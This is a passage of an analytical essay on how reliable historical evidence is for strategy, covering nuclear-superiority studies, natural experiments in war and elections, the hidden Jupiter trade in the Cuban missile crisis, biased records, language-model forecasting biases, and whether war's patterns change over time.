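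Kroenig's 52 observations came from only 20 crises. Some crises involved several pairs of opponents, making 26 pairs in all, and each pair was counted twice, once from each side. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, compared this to an exit poll that counts each voter twice, once as voting for one candidate and once as voting against the other. Kroenig (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, replied that researchers normally count participants, because both sides in a crisis can fail. States with nuclear superiority achieved their goals 53% of the time and inferior states 15%. Counting by crisis, at least one superior state achieved its goals in 11 of the 20, and at least one inferior state did in four. Superior states did better by either count, but the difference comes from a handful of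 crises.

Sechser and Fuhrmann found that the effect of nuclear superiority disappeared when they took alliances into account. Kroenig scored the Berlin crisis of 1961 as a Soviet victory. The United States had far more warheads, so this case counts against the theory. But Kroenig also paired the Soviet Union with Britain and with France, whose own arsenals were tiny or nonexistent, and this produced four observations that agreed with the theory. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that Britain and France relied on American weapons.

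Kroenig answered with the Suez crisis of 1956, in which the United States pressed Britain and France to withdraw while the Soviet Union threatened them. Crediting Britain with the American arsenal there would be absurd. Both examples are good, and no single rule for counting an ally's arsenal fits both crises. Kroenig also reported that the finding held when he removed every state with a nuclear protector.

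Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, first reran the analysis without changing any of Kroenig's historical judgments. The original p-value was 0.003, meaning a result this strong would turn up about three times in a thousand if superiority had no effect. Kroenig had tried to account for the link between the two observations of each pair, but a data error produced 17 groups instead of 26. Correcting the error and applying a standard adjustment for small samples raised the p-value to 0.039. A better adjustment raised it to 0.072, just over the usual cutoff of 0.05. Dropping Britain and France now made the result insignificant too.

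The evidence at p = 0.072 is not much weaker than at p = 0.039, so crossing the cutoff means little in itself. The result's sensitivity to individual crises is more worrying. Higgins and colleagues also questioned several of the cases. Israel may have had no usable bomb in 1967, and estimates of the Indian and Pakistani arsenals around 2000 overlap so much that nobody can say which was larger. In their analysis, winning was associated with having weapons that could survive a first strike, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases.

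The rival data on threats also have problems. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, reports that states with nuclear weapons succeeded in 20% of their attempts at coercion and states without them in 32%. Kroenig called such results bizarre, since they suggest that weakness helps a state coerce others. But they needn't be bizarre. As the dispute over $100 shows, if strong states ask for more, they can fail as often as weak ones and still gain more because of their strength.

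Kroenig and a co-author later counted the threats that states had made. Kroenig reports in *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* that nuclear states had tried to coerce non-nuclear or weaker nuclear states 49 times since 1945, and had never tried to coerce a state with a larger arsenal. This evidence is not decisive, because 42 of the 49 targets had no nuclear weapons and only seven threats were between nuclear powers.

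Even labelling the cases takes judgment. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States was the challenger if the story starts with Soviet missiles already in Cuba, and the defender if it starts a few months earlier. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* raised this problem and also pointed out a form of confounding, in which ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, and their ambition or danger may also affect how their crises end. *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (Logan 2022) found that the results of two prominent studies change with how one measures the nuclear balance. Leaders often had poor information about the balance and considered more than the number of warheads.

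Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that both camps have neglected how states select themselves into crises. When states can back out before a crisis, those that stay in are well matched, so nobody can predict the winner. This doesn't apply to threats that take the target by surprise, because the target had no chance to back out. Some American analysts use past crises to justify a larger arsenal, and Preble and Ruiz (2026) argue against them in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*. The record is too weak to justify a larger arsenal, but it doesn't show that superiority is useless.

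### When something close to chance decided

Kroenig concedes that a firmer answer would take thousands of nuclear crises, or an experiment that assigned superiority at random. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers have found a few natural experiments in which something close to chance decided who was killed, shelled or bombed. Chance removes confounding because it is unrelated to intelligence, ambition or anything else that might affect the outcome.

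In November 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded beside the place where he had been speaking. *Hit or Miss?*, a 2009 paper by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, relies on such accidents. It compares successful assassination attempts with failed ones, because countries where someone tries to kill the leader are often in trouble already, and comparing them with calm countries would mislead. Jones and Olken collected 298 attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004, of which 59 killed the leader, and focused on those in which the attacker used a weapon. A move to democracy was about 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was killed than after a failed attempt. The deaths of democratic leaders had no such effect. Small conflicts tended to get worse after a leader was killed.

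The 13 points measure the difference between a death and a narrow escape. Some of that difference could come from survivors who tightened their control, so it doesn't show how a death compares with no attempt. The figure is also an average over 130 years and many kinds of regime, so it gives little idea of what would follow the death of a particular ruler with a given successor. Most autocracies in the data stayed autocracies whether the ruler died or survived.

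Jason Lyall's *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, also from 2009, is about Russian artillery fire in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005. Russian gunners often fired at irregular intervals and with no clear target, and some were drunk. Lyall argues that they therefore hit villages almost at random. He paired shelled villages with similar ones that had not been shelled and compared insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after the shelling. Attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others, whereas most scholars had expected shelling to create more insurgents.

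The design depends on Lyall's account of how the gunners chose targets. If they tended to spare villages where trouble was about to increase, the comparison would be unfair, and pairing villages can only account for recorded differences. Ninety days is also a short time in a long insurgency. The result doesn't show whether the shelling helped Russia win or what lasting resentment it caused.

Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin's 2018 paper, *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, uses a stronger source of chance to study American bombing in South Vietnam. The US military rated the security of each hamlet by computer, combining the answers to 169 questions into a score and rounding it to one of five grades. Planners saw the grade but not the score, and hamlets with worse grades got more bombing. Dell and Querubin found the algorithm and reconstructed the scores, so they could compare hamlets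 just on either side of a rounding threshold. For example, two hamlets with scores of 2.49 and 2.51 were practically the same, but one got a worse grade and more bombs.

The bombing backfired. Going from no air strikes to the average number raised the chance that a hamlet had a local Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points. The average chance across hamlets was 38%. Bombing also increased Viet Cong attacks and weakened local government. Strictly, these estimates apply to hamlets near a threshold. They don't show how the bombing of North Vietnam affected the government in Hanoi, or what would have happened if the United States had bombed nowhere.

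The studies of Chechnya and Vietnam found opposite effects of indiscriminate force on insurgents. The difference might come from the weapons, the length of time studied, the insurgents' organisation or their outside support, and two wars are too few to show which. A general planning a third campaign can reject both the view that indiscriminate force always suppresses insurgents and the view that it always inflames them, but he cannot tell which result to expect.

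### Do moderate candidates win more votes?

Elections produce more of these accidents, because candidates often win by a few votes. Parties have long argued about whether they do better with moderate candidates. A simple comparison of moderates with extremists is badly confounded, because moderates tend to run in competitive districts and extremists in safe ones.

Andrew Hall's 2015 paper, *What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?*, looks at primaries for the US House of Representatives from 1980 to 2010 in which a relatively extreme candidate faced a relatively moderate one. Hall estimated the candidates' positions from who had donated to them. When a primary was nearly tied, the winner was decided almost by chance, so districts where the extremist barely won should resemble districts where the moderate barely won. Nominating the extremist lowered the party's share of the general election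 vote by about 9 to 13 percentage points and its chance of winning the seat by 35 to 54 points.

These effects are enormous, but chance chose between candidates who may have differed in more than their opinions. If extremists also tend to be less experienced or worse at campaigning, some of the penalty comes from those traits. A party that persuaded the same politician to adopt more moderate positions might gain much less than one that nominated a moderate instead. Close primaries between an extremist and a moderate are also unusual, and American voters now split their votes between the parties less often than they did in the 1980s.

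Democrats argued over the size of the effect in 2025 and 2026. The election analysts at Split Ticket score candidates by how far they beat the expected result in their district, and moderates do clearly better by this measure. The political scientists Adam Bonica and Jake Grumbach objected that the method exaggerates the advantage, and the data journalist G. Elliott Morris estimated it at only a point or two.

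The estimated benefit of moderation depends on which factors go into the expected result. Suppose moderates raise more money. If they raise it because they are moderate, an analyst who adjusts for money removes part of the benefit of moderation. If they raise it because they are talented, an analyst who doesn't adjust for money attributes the effect of talent to moderation. Analysts can't tell from election results alone which adjustment is right. Even a one-point advantage would decide a few very close seats, so a party could reasonably prefer moderates there while doubting that moderation would win it other seats.

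### Forecasting and giving orders

The 74% success rate in the invented army is useful for forecasting. A foreign observer who knows only that one of its generals is attacking should expect the attack to succeed 74% of the time. The forecast works as long as the generals go on choosing as they always have, but it fails if a commander uses it to change their choices. Much of what a strategist learns from history likewise helps in predicting how other people's wars will go, but is much less reliable as a guide to what to do.

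Strategists can rely more on the record to guide their own choices when they know why earlier commanders chose as they did, or when something close to chance, such as a rounding error, made the choice. Such accidents mostly affect small decisions, such as which hamlet to bomb, rather than invasions or alliances. The record therefore gives the weakest evidence about cause and effect for the largest decisions, and strategists have to fall back on theory and close study of individual cases.

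Other archives probably contain natural experiments like Dell and Querubin's, which went unnoticed for decades until someone worked out how an old computer program had rounded its scores. An AI that could read every archive might find them. It could also recover more of what past commanders knew, which would reveal some causes that are now hidden. It could not recover reasons that nobody wrote down, or find a natural experiment where chance played no part.

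## How accurate is the record?

The calculations so far depend on historians knowing what each side did and who won. But governments and generals often have reasons to hide what they did, and reporters miss a lot even when nobody is hiding anything.

### How the Cuban missile crisis ended

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded their removal. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw them. In public he got only an American promise not to invade Cuba, and most Americans concluded that Kennedy had won by standing firm.

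The evening before, Kennedy had sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy told him that the United States would also remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey within four or five months. Only nine American officials knew about this, according to Portside's *The Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023).

The Kennedys worked hard to keep the trade secret. When Khrushchev wrote to confirm it, Robert Kennedy handed the letter back, saying that it could ruin his political career. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) describes how the president told three of his predecessors that he had refused a trade. He also secretly edited a magazine article that accused Adlai Stevenson, his own ambassador to the United Nations, of wanting "a Munich" because he had favoured a trade. The typescript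 with Kennedy's handwriting did not survive.

Secrecy also led honest witnesses to give false accounts. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, put John McNaughton, a Defense Department lawyer, in charge of removing the Jupiters and told him not to ask why (National Security Archive, 2023). McNaughton later told an interviewer that the operation had nothing to do with the crisis.

Leslie Gelb, a former president of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *The Myth That Screwed Up 50 Years of U.S. Foreign Policy* (2012) that the false version did lasting harm by setting a standard of toughness no later president could meet and making compromise with enemies look like weakness. A United States Institute of Peace paper recounts the military historian Eliot Cohen's stronger charge that overconfidence after the crisis helped lead to the Vietnam War. Cohen's charge is hard to establish, because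 the myth can't have misled McNamara and two other senior advisers on Vietnam, Dean Rusk and McGeorge Bundy, who were among the nine who knew about the Jupiters. But Lyndon Johnson, who made the decision to escalate, was never told.

The old version also appears in the data. Duck of Minerva's *On the Legitimating Effects of Brinksmanship* (2022) points out that two major datasets, including International Crisis Behavior, code the crisis as an American victory. The label is defensible, since the United States got the missiles out of Cuba and gave up 15 obsolete ones of its own. But a researcher who uses it to test whether threats work will attribute the result to the threat alone, when the threat and a concession produced it together.

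### Memoirs and tapes

For years, historians of the Cuban missile crisis had little to go on except what the participants chose to write. According to George Washington University, they built their accounts around officials' memoirs, particularly Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969, after his death. Even *Essence of Decision*, Graham Allison's classic study of how governments decide, drew heavily on these memoirs.

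President Kennedy secretly taped many of his advisers' meetings. Sheldon Stern, a historian at the Kennedy Library, was the first person from outside the group to hear the recordings. He checks Robert Kennedy's memoir against them, claim by claim, in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*. Robert Kennedy's papers included his warning, from the first day, that bombing the missile sites would "kill an awful lot of people". His biographer Arthur Schlesinger quoted it as evidence that he had opposed military action from the start. On the tape, Robert Kennedy argues that bombing is too weak a response and that the United States should invade.

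Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, says that Rusk, then secretary of state, frequently missed meetings, but he attended 19 of the 20 that President Kennedy recorded. The memoir also credits Robert Kennedy with the idea of ignoring Khrushchev's demand for a trade and answering an earlier, milder letter instead. But the president secretly accepted the trade, against the advice of nearly everyone in the room. Some of the distortion came from Theodore Sorensen, another of the nine, who edited the book and admitted in 1989 that he had cut the diary's explicit references to the deal.

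The tapes also have limits. They accurately record what Kennedy said, but some of it was false, as in his calls to the former presidents. There is no tape of the conversation with Dobrynin. Historians who know the recordings well also describe them differently. Stern writes that McNamara strenuously opposed the trade, while *The Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* lists him among those who supported removing the Jupiters as part of a settlement. McNamara may have expressed both views on different days.

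### The losing side's history of the Eastern Front

After 1945 the US Army employed hundreds of former German officers to write studies of the Second World War. Franz Halder, who had been chief of the German army's general staff until 1942, directed much of the work. The Americans wanted to know how to fight the Soviet Union, and they had no access to Soviet archives. In these studies, and in the popular memoirs of Erich von Manstein and Heinz Guderian, the generals portrayed themselves as skilled professionals who lost because of the enemy's superior numbers, terrible weather and Hitler's meddling. They said little about their part in planning the invasion of the Soviet Union, and less about their army's part in mass murder.

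Halder's wartime diary is evidence against this version. On 3 July 1941, less than two weeks into the invasion, he wrote that the Germans had practically won. By August he admitted that they had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already identified 360. Halder's own staff had underestimated the Soviet army, as Hitler had.

The British military writer Basil Liddell Hart did much to introduce the German generals to English-speaking readers, and he had a personal stake in what they wrote. He persuaded Guderian to add a paragraph to the English edition of Guderian's memoirs crediting Liddell Hart's influence on German tank warfare. The political scientist John Mearsheimer showed in a 1988 book that the paragraph is missing from the German edition.

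As late as 1980, American defence planners consulted two of the generals, Hermann Balck and Friedrich von Mellenthin, on how NATO could hold off a larger Soviet army. Both had useful experience of fighting while outnumbered. But Western officers had heard far less from the Soviet commanders who had beaten the Germans. A reader who learned about the war from the memoirs would know a lot about German tactics but very little about why they failed.

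### Covert action

Lindsey O'Rourke's 2018 book, *Covert Regime Change*, counts 70 American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War, 64 of them covert and six overt. Some of the covert attempts, such as the Bay of Pigs, became public almost at once, but anyone at the time who relied on what the US government admitted would have missed more than nine-tenths of the total. Failed operations are also more likely to come to light, and this selection effect could make covert regime change look less effective than it is.

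Records of elections can also leave out secret foreign help. Dov Levin found that the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia intervened in 117 foreign elections between 1946 and 2000, about one in nine of the competitive national elections he examined. The United States carried out 81 of these interventions and Moscow 36, and about two-thirds were covert. Levin estimates that an intervention raised the favoured side's share of the vote by about three percentage points on average. Someone who studied the campaign without knowing about the foreign help would credit those three points to the candidate.

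Both counts are probably too low, because researchers can count a secret operation only after evidence of it has emerged. American archives are more open than Russian ones, so the gap between 81 and 36 may partly reflect which country released more documents.

### What reporters and coders miss

Much of the violence in a war happens where there is nobody to report it. Nils Weidmann tested how much this matters in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, published in 2016. He compared media-based data on violence in Afghanistan with leaked US military incident logs. The media were more likely to report an incident in areas with mobile phone coverage. Other researchers had found more violence in places with mobile coverage and concluded that phones help rebels to organise. Weidmann's comparison suggests that part of that pattern exists because phones make violence more likely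 to be reported. The military logs are incomplete too, since soldiers mostly record what happens near them.

Even for large wars, scholars have to reduce an untidy history to a few labels. Reiter and colleagues checked four of these labels for the 95 interstate wars: whether the war belonged on the list, who took part, who started it and how it ended. They would recode more than 30% of the wars. They applied the original project's rules, so their changes correct mistakes and don't come from a different definition of war.

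Random mistakes of this kind make real differences look smaller. Suppose a fraction *e* of outcomes is wrong, with victories and defeats equally likely to be swapped. An observed difference between two win rates is then

observed difference = (1 − 2e) × true difference

If 10% of wins and 10% of losses are recorded wrongly, a strategy that wins 60% of the time appears to win 58%, and one that wins 50% still appears to win 50%. The number of wars needed to tell them apart rises from about 384 per strategy to about 605. Mistakes that favor one strategy are worse, because they can create a difference where none exists. If historians tend to call a war a defeat when the plan looks foolish in hindsight, such plans will seem to lose more often than they do. Higgins and colleagues dealt with uncertainty about how to code nuclear crises by checking how the result changed under other reasonable codings,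 which more studies could do.

### How the gaps reach language models

A language model learns about war from what people have written, so it might inherit these gaps. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, looked for signs of this in 22 countries. She measured press attention as the number of English-language news articles per violent or protest event, which was 0.29 for Myanmar and 63.9 for Israel.

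She then asked two models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, whether deaths in a given country would rise more than 30% above their recent level over a 30-day period. The models received only the country's name and the dates. For comparison, she fitted a logistic regression to 11 measures of recent violence, such as total deaths and whether deaths were rising, but did not include the country as an input. Of the 660 test cases, 132 were escalations.

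She scored the forecasts by F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of predicted escalations that happened, with recall *R*, the share of actual escalations that the forecaster predicted:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Forecaster | Little-covered countries | Middle group | Heavily covered countries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
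| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven little-covered countries, so its score there is the same as if it had followed a rule of always predicting escalation. GPT-4o never predicted escalation in the heavily covered countries, so it missed all five escalations there. Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into types instead of forecasting.

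That seems right, but the study doesn't show that thin press coverage was the cause. Llama also predicted escalation every time for Israel and Ukraine, and never for Poland or Belarus, so its answers may have reflected each country's reputation for violence. The regression also had the advantage of data on recent deaths, which the models lacked. In a second test, Nemkova gave the models three monthly counts of events, and their overall scores fell to 0.252 for Llama and 0.168 for GPT-4o. But event counts are a weaker predictor of deaths than earlier deaths are. Both models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones. The heavily covered group had only five escalations, which is too few to say much about it.

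A model's answer can depend on the language of the question as well as on the country. Christoph Steinert and Daniel Kazenwadel asked GPT-3.5, an even older model, how many people had died in particular airstrikes. They asked about Israeli strikes in Hebrew and Arabic, and about Turkish strikes in Turkish and Kurdish. The model's estimates were about a third lower in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked, and some of its answers denied that a strike had happened. Asking in both languages would reveal the disagreement, but the average of two biased estimates may still be wrong.

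Wording has a similar effect within a single language. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) had four small general-purpose models classify descriptions of events in Nigeria and Cameroon. One model mislabelled up to 18% of battles as attacks on civilians and never made the opposite mistake. Phrases that made a party sound illegitimate changed as many as two-thirds of the answers for Cameroon. Two models that Muki and Owolabi trained on 81,104 events in Africa hardly changed their answers, and agreed with human coders at least 94% of the time. Better training data can therefore remove much of the problem. But the coders work largely from news and official reports, so a model can agree with them perfectly and still miss whatever those reports leave out.

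### Could a careful reader have found the deal?

A reader who knows that generals blame dead dictators and that politicians exaggerate their own firmness can discount what they write. An AI could check these accounts more thoroughly than any historian by comparing every memoir, cable and newspaper in every language. The Cuban missile crisis is a good test, because we now know what happened and can ask when the evidence was sufficient to show it.

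Some people guessed almost immediately that the United States had agreed to trade its Jupiter missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union had publicly demanded this trade on 27 October 1962. In January 1963 Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome and found that "almost everyone" he spoke to suspected an agreement, partly because the Americans wanted to start removing the missiles by 1 April. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April.

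Suppose a reader at the time thought a deal and no deal equally likely. Removal of the missiles by the end of April was nearly certain if there was a deal, and might still have had a 30% chance if there was none, since the missiles were obsolete and the Americans were offering submarines to replace them. Seeing the missiles removed by then would raise the reader's probability of a deal from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.3), or about 77%. McNamara told Congress that there had been "absolutely no deal", but he would have said that in either case, so his denial should hardly change the estimate.

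More clues followed. Former Turkish prime minister İsmet İnönü told parliament in 1970 that his government had learned of an American deal with the Soviet Union. Soviet writers began claiming that Robert Kennedy had made a specific promise. In 1971 Graham Allison thought the hints in *Thirteen Days* made the bargain completely clear, but other American scholars kept denying it existed. Bernstein's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (1980) used newly declassified papers to establish that Kennedy had made a "hedged promise" to withdraw the Jupiters. Two years later, six of the nine officials confirmed the promise in Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* but insisted it had not been a deal.

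So a good reader could have strongly suspected the trade in 1963 and been fairly sure of it by 1980, years before Bundy and Sorensen admitted to the cover-up. The myth survived anyway because, as Gelb says in *Lessons From the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Gelb and Gwertzman), "People understood the fact, but not the significance." This suggests that a tireless and unsentimental reader would have done better than the human experts of the time.

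However, such a reader would have to avoid counting repetition as confirmation. By the formula for correlated results given earlier, a hundred books whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, because they all rely on *Thirteen Days*, provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent books. The popular version appears far more often in a language model's training text than a speech in the Turkish parliament does, and the model would have to use reasoning to correct for that imbalance.

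The trade was also an unusually easy secret to uncover. It involved two governments, and the Soviets kept Dobrynin's report of the meeting even though the Americans had returned Khrushchev's letter. The missiles were too big to remove unnoticed. A decision that one leader makes and never has to carry out may leave no evidence.

A strategist studying the Cuban missile crisis would most like to know what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused a private promise and insisted on a public trade. Bernstein had to leave the question open in 1980. In 1987 Rusk disclosed that Kennedy had prepared a plan in which the United Nations would propose the trade and the United States would accept it. If that is true, Kennedy was more willing to give way than almost anyone had thought. But the plan was never used, and the evidence for it is Rusk's memory 25 years later.

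## How long do the lessons of past conflicts stay true?

A president in a nuclear crisis today could know exactly what Kennedy was willing to trade in 1962 and still be unsure how much that applies now. Missiles are more accurate, Washington and Moscow have had a direct line since 1963, and every nuclear government has studied the Cuban case.

Nonstationarity is change over time in the rules that link actions to outcomes. In war and politics, its main sources include new technology and new institutions. The machine gun, for example, ended the massed cavalry charge. Hubert Humphrey won the Democratic presidential nomination in 1968 without entering any primaries, because party leaders still controlled most of the delegates. The party then changed its rules, and skill at courting those leaders lost most of its value.

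A lesson can also stop being true because an opponent learns it and acts on it. Suppose an invader can attack along the coast or through the hills, and wins 80% of the time on an unguarded route and 40% on a guarded one. Past defenders always guarded the coast, so attacks through the hills have succeeded 80% of the time. A new defender who reads that record moves the army to the hills, and the invader's chance there drops to 40%. If the defender instead picks a route at random each time, with equal odds, attacks on either route succeed 60% of the time and the record no longer helps the invader choose between them.

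Opponents don't always learn in time. German tanks surprised the French by coming through the Ardennes forest in 1940. The Germans surprised the Americans in the same place in December 1944, although this offensive failed.

### How many current wars is history worth?

We can put rough numbers on this by giving the relevance of a war a half-life. If relevance halves every *h* years, a war that began *t* years ago counts as 2^(−t/h) of a current one. With a new war every *d* years, all past wars together are worth about

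h / (d × ln 2)

current wars, where ln 2 is about 0.69. At the average rate given earlier, one interstate war every 1.91 years, a half-life of 20 years makes all of history worth about 15 current wars, and the First World War counts for 2% of one. With a half-life of five years, history is worth about four.

By the formula used earlier, 15 wars divided between two strategies are not quite enough to distinguish one that always wins from one that wins half the time. American presidential elections are even rarer. If their lessons have a 20-year half-life, a campaign manager has the equivalent of about seven elections to learn from.

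These half-lives are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones. But strategists have to choose something like a half-life whenever they decide how much weight to give an old case. They will follow advice that has stopped working if they discount old cases too slowly, and they will mistake luck for skill if they discount them so quickly that few are left.

### Has war changed since 1823?

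If war had followed the same patterns for two centuries, we could give old wars as much weight as recent ones. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, found that two basic features of war may have stayed the same. Clauset tested ideas from Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and pacifist who began collecting statistics on wars in the first half of the twentieth century.

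Richardson thought that wars start at random at a constant rate, so that a long peace makes the next war neither more nor less likely. He also thought that the sizes of wars follow a power law, in which the probability of a war with *x* battle deaths is proportional to x^(−α). Under a power law, a few cases can be far larger than all the others. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, Clauset writes, about 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

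Clauset analyzed the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. The gaps between them were consistent with wars starting at a constant rate. The sizes of the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths were consistent with a single power law with an exponent (α) of about 1.53.

Clauset called a war large if it was in the top quarter of the 95 wars by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. To test whether chance could explain the drop, he simulated thousands of alternative histories in which the odds of a war being large never changed. Each simulation kept the real starting years and gave every war a size drawn at random from the 95 real ones. Of these histories, 62% contained a period at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003, and about 11% contained one at least as violent as 1914 to 1939.

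Clauset also calculated how long the peace would have to last before it counted as evidence of a change. If large wars kept starting once every 12.8 years, as they had since 1940, the pattern would become statistically significant about 100 years after 2003. Even with no large wars, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. In an interview for Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller similarly estimated that it would take another 70 to 75 years without one of the very largest wars to show a change.

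Clauset's test is weak because it would need another century to detect a change. He acknowledges that there have been few large wars and that his results rule out only a dramatic change. The rules could change more than once before anyone could confirm the first change from the number and size of wars.

### The replies to Clauset

Braumoeller agreed with Clauset about the size of wars but not about how often conflicts begin. In his book *Only the Dead* (2019), he relied mainly on data on uses of force between states, which are far more common than wars. He divided the number of conflicts each year by the number of pairs of states that could realistically reach each other.

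Braumoeller explained his test on Rob Wiblin's podcast. He compares the rate of conflict before and after a given year, then shuffles the years thousands of times to see how large a difference could arise by chance. He repeats this for many possible dates and corrects for the number tried. The clearest break came at the end of the Cold War, when the rate fell by more than half. Another came in the early 1850s, around the time that the Concert of Europe, an arrangement among the great powers to manage their disputes, broke down. Braumoeller therefore attributes the changes to international orders of this kind. Before the drop at the end of the Cold War, the rate had long been rising and had quadrupled since 1815, according to a passage from his book in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019).

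The economist Michael Spagat accepts much of this but objects to Braumoeller's treatment of war sizes. Braumoeller found no significant difference between the power laws for wars before and after the Second World War, and then assumed that both sets followed the same distribution. With so few large wars, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Statisticians in Oslo did find a difference. Nils Lid Hjort first replied to Clauset on a University of Oslo blog in 2018. He calculated that the median war killed 11,808 soldiers before 1945 and 5,330 afterwards. Among wars above Clauset's threshold of 7,061 deaths, the clearest break came in February 1965, early in the Vietnam War, when α rose from 1.45 to 1.93. That change would cut the chance that a war above the threshold kills a million soldiers from about 11% to 1%.

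Hjort reported a p-value of 0.007 for the break. But he chose the date with the clearest difference before testing it, which makes a chance result look less likely than it is. When he looked for a break without choosing a date in advance, one test gave no significant result and a more sensitive one gave a p-value of 0.06.

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, developed a method that used all 95 wars instead of only the largest, and found that the most likely break was in 1950. Hjort told the university's research magazine, Apollon, that it might also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, used different techniques and found several breaks, the earliest in the nineteenth century. Wars probably became smaller at some point after 1945, but the evidence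 is too limited to date the change or show that it will last.

The rate at which wars start may also change over time. Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, noted that the world had gone 17 years without an interstate war, not counting the arguable case of Russia's undeclared war in Ukraine. If wars started at a constant rate, fewer than one gap in a thousand should last that long. Reiter wondered whether those who had been optimistic about peace were right but early. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than two years later.

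Even if Clauset is entirely right, his result would give strategists little reason to trust the lessons of past conflicts. Wars could keep starting at the same rate and killing the same number of people while the methods that win them change completely. Similarly, a city can have the same number of house fires every year for a century while the usual cause changes from candles to faulty wiring.

### Do the causes of conflict change?

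Researchers can test this more directly by fitting a statistical model to one period and checking how well it predicts another. The Correlates of War project's early studies found that the causes of war differed between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but its scholars later looked for one general model. Jenke and Gelpi (2017), in *Theme and Variations*, tested such models on cases not used to fit them. They concluded that the causes of war change substantially between eras, and warned especially against applying Cold War findings to other periods. This is a problem for the study of nuclear crises, most of which happened during the Cold War.

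An earlier study, *A Neural Network Analysis of Militarized Disputes, 1885–1992*, gives a more hopeful answer. Lagazio and Russett trained a small neural network on pairs of states during the Cold War. It correctly identified 82% of the disputes in that period and 72% of the cases without a dispute. For the decades before the Cold War, it got nearly 65% of each right. Guessing would get 50%, so the network kept a little over half of its advantage over guessing in the earlier period. Trade, democracy and membership of international organisations were important to its predictions in both periods.

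Lagazio and Russett read this as evidence that much the same patterns held throughout. That reading is reasonable, but 65% accuracy is less useful than it sounds. About 95% of cases in this kind of data involve no dispute, so a model that is right for 65% of disputes and 65% of non-disputes would raise about ten false alarms for every correct warning.

Models of instability within countries have also become less accurate over time. One well-known model from 2010 identified partly democratic governments split by factions as the most likely to collapse or face a revolt. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that the model was most accurate between 1995 and 2004, the years its creators had used to test it. It did relatively poorly afterwards, and the Arab uprisings explained only part of the decline. Testing a model on unseen cases guards against some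 mistakes, but a model that predicts well in one decade may still predict poorly in the next.

### Drones and jammers in Ukraine

Military methods can quickly lose their value. In late 2022, a Ukrainian unit near Donetsk flew the same commercial quadcopter for six months. According to an officer's account in Euromaidan Press, the unit moved in January 2023 to a sector where Russian forces were jamming radio signals, and it lost the use of three such drones within two weeks.

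Drone operators responded to jamming by changing frequencies. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, reports that most small attack drones in 2023 used two frequencies, 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and armies needed many more jammers to cover them all. Engineers also began connecting drones to their operators with a thin optical fibre that unwinds in flight, which leaves no radio link to jam.

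Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the MilTech War*, divide four years of drone development into eight phases averaging about six months. They argue that fibre-optic drones made the jamming contest obsolete in 2024. That seems too strong, because Molloy's interviewees reported that radio-controlled drones were still useful, and GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Ukrainian radio links that have held up well against jamming because operators can keep reconfiguring them. But nobody disputes that each side responds quickly to the other. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research organisation CNA, told CEPA that new drones and new defences appear every two weeks to three months.

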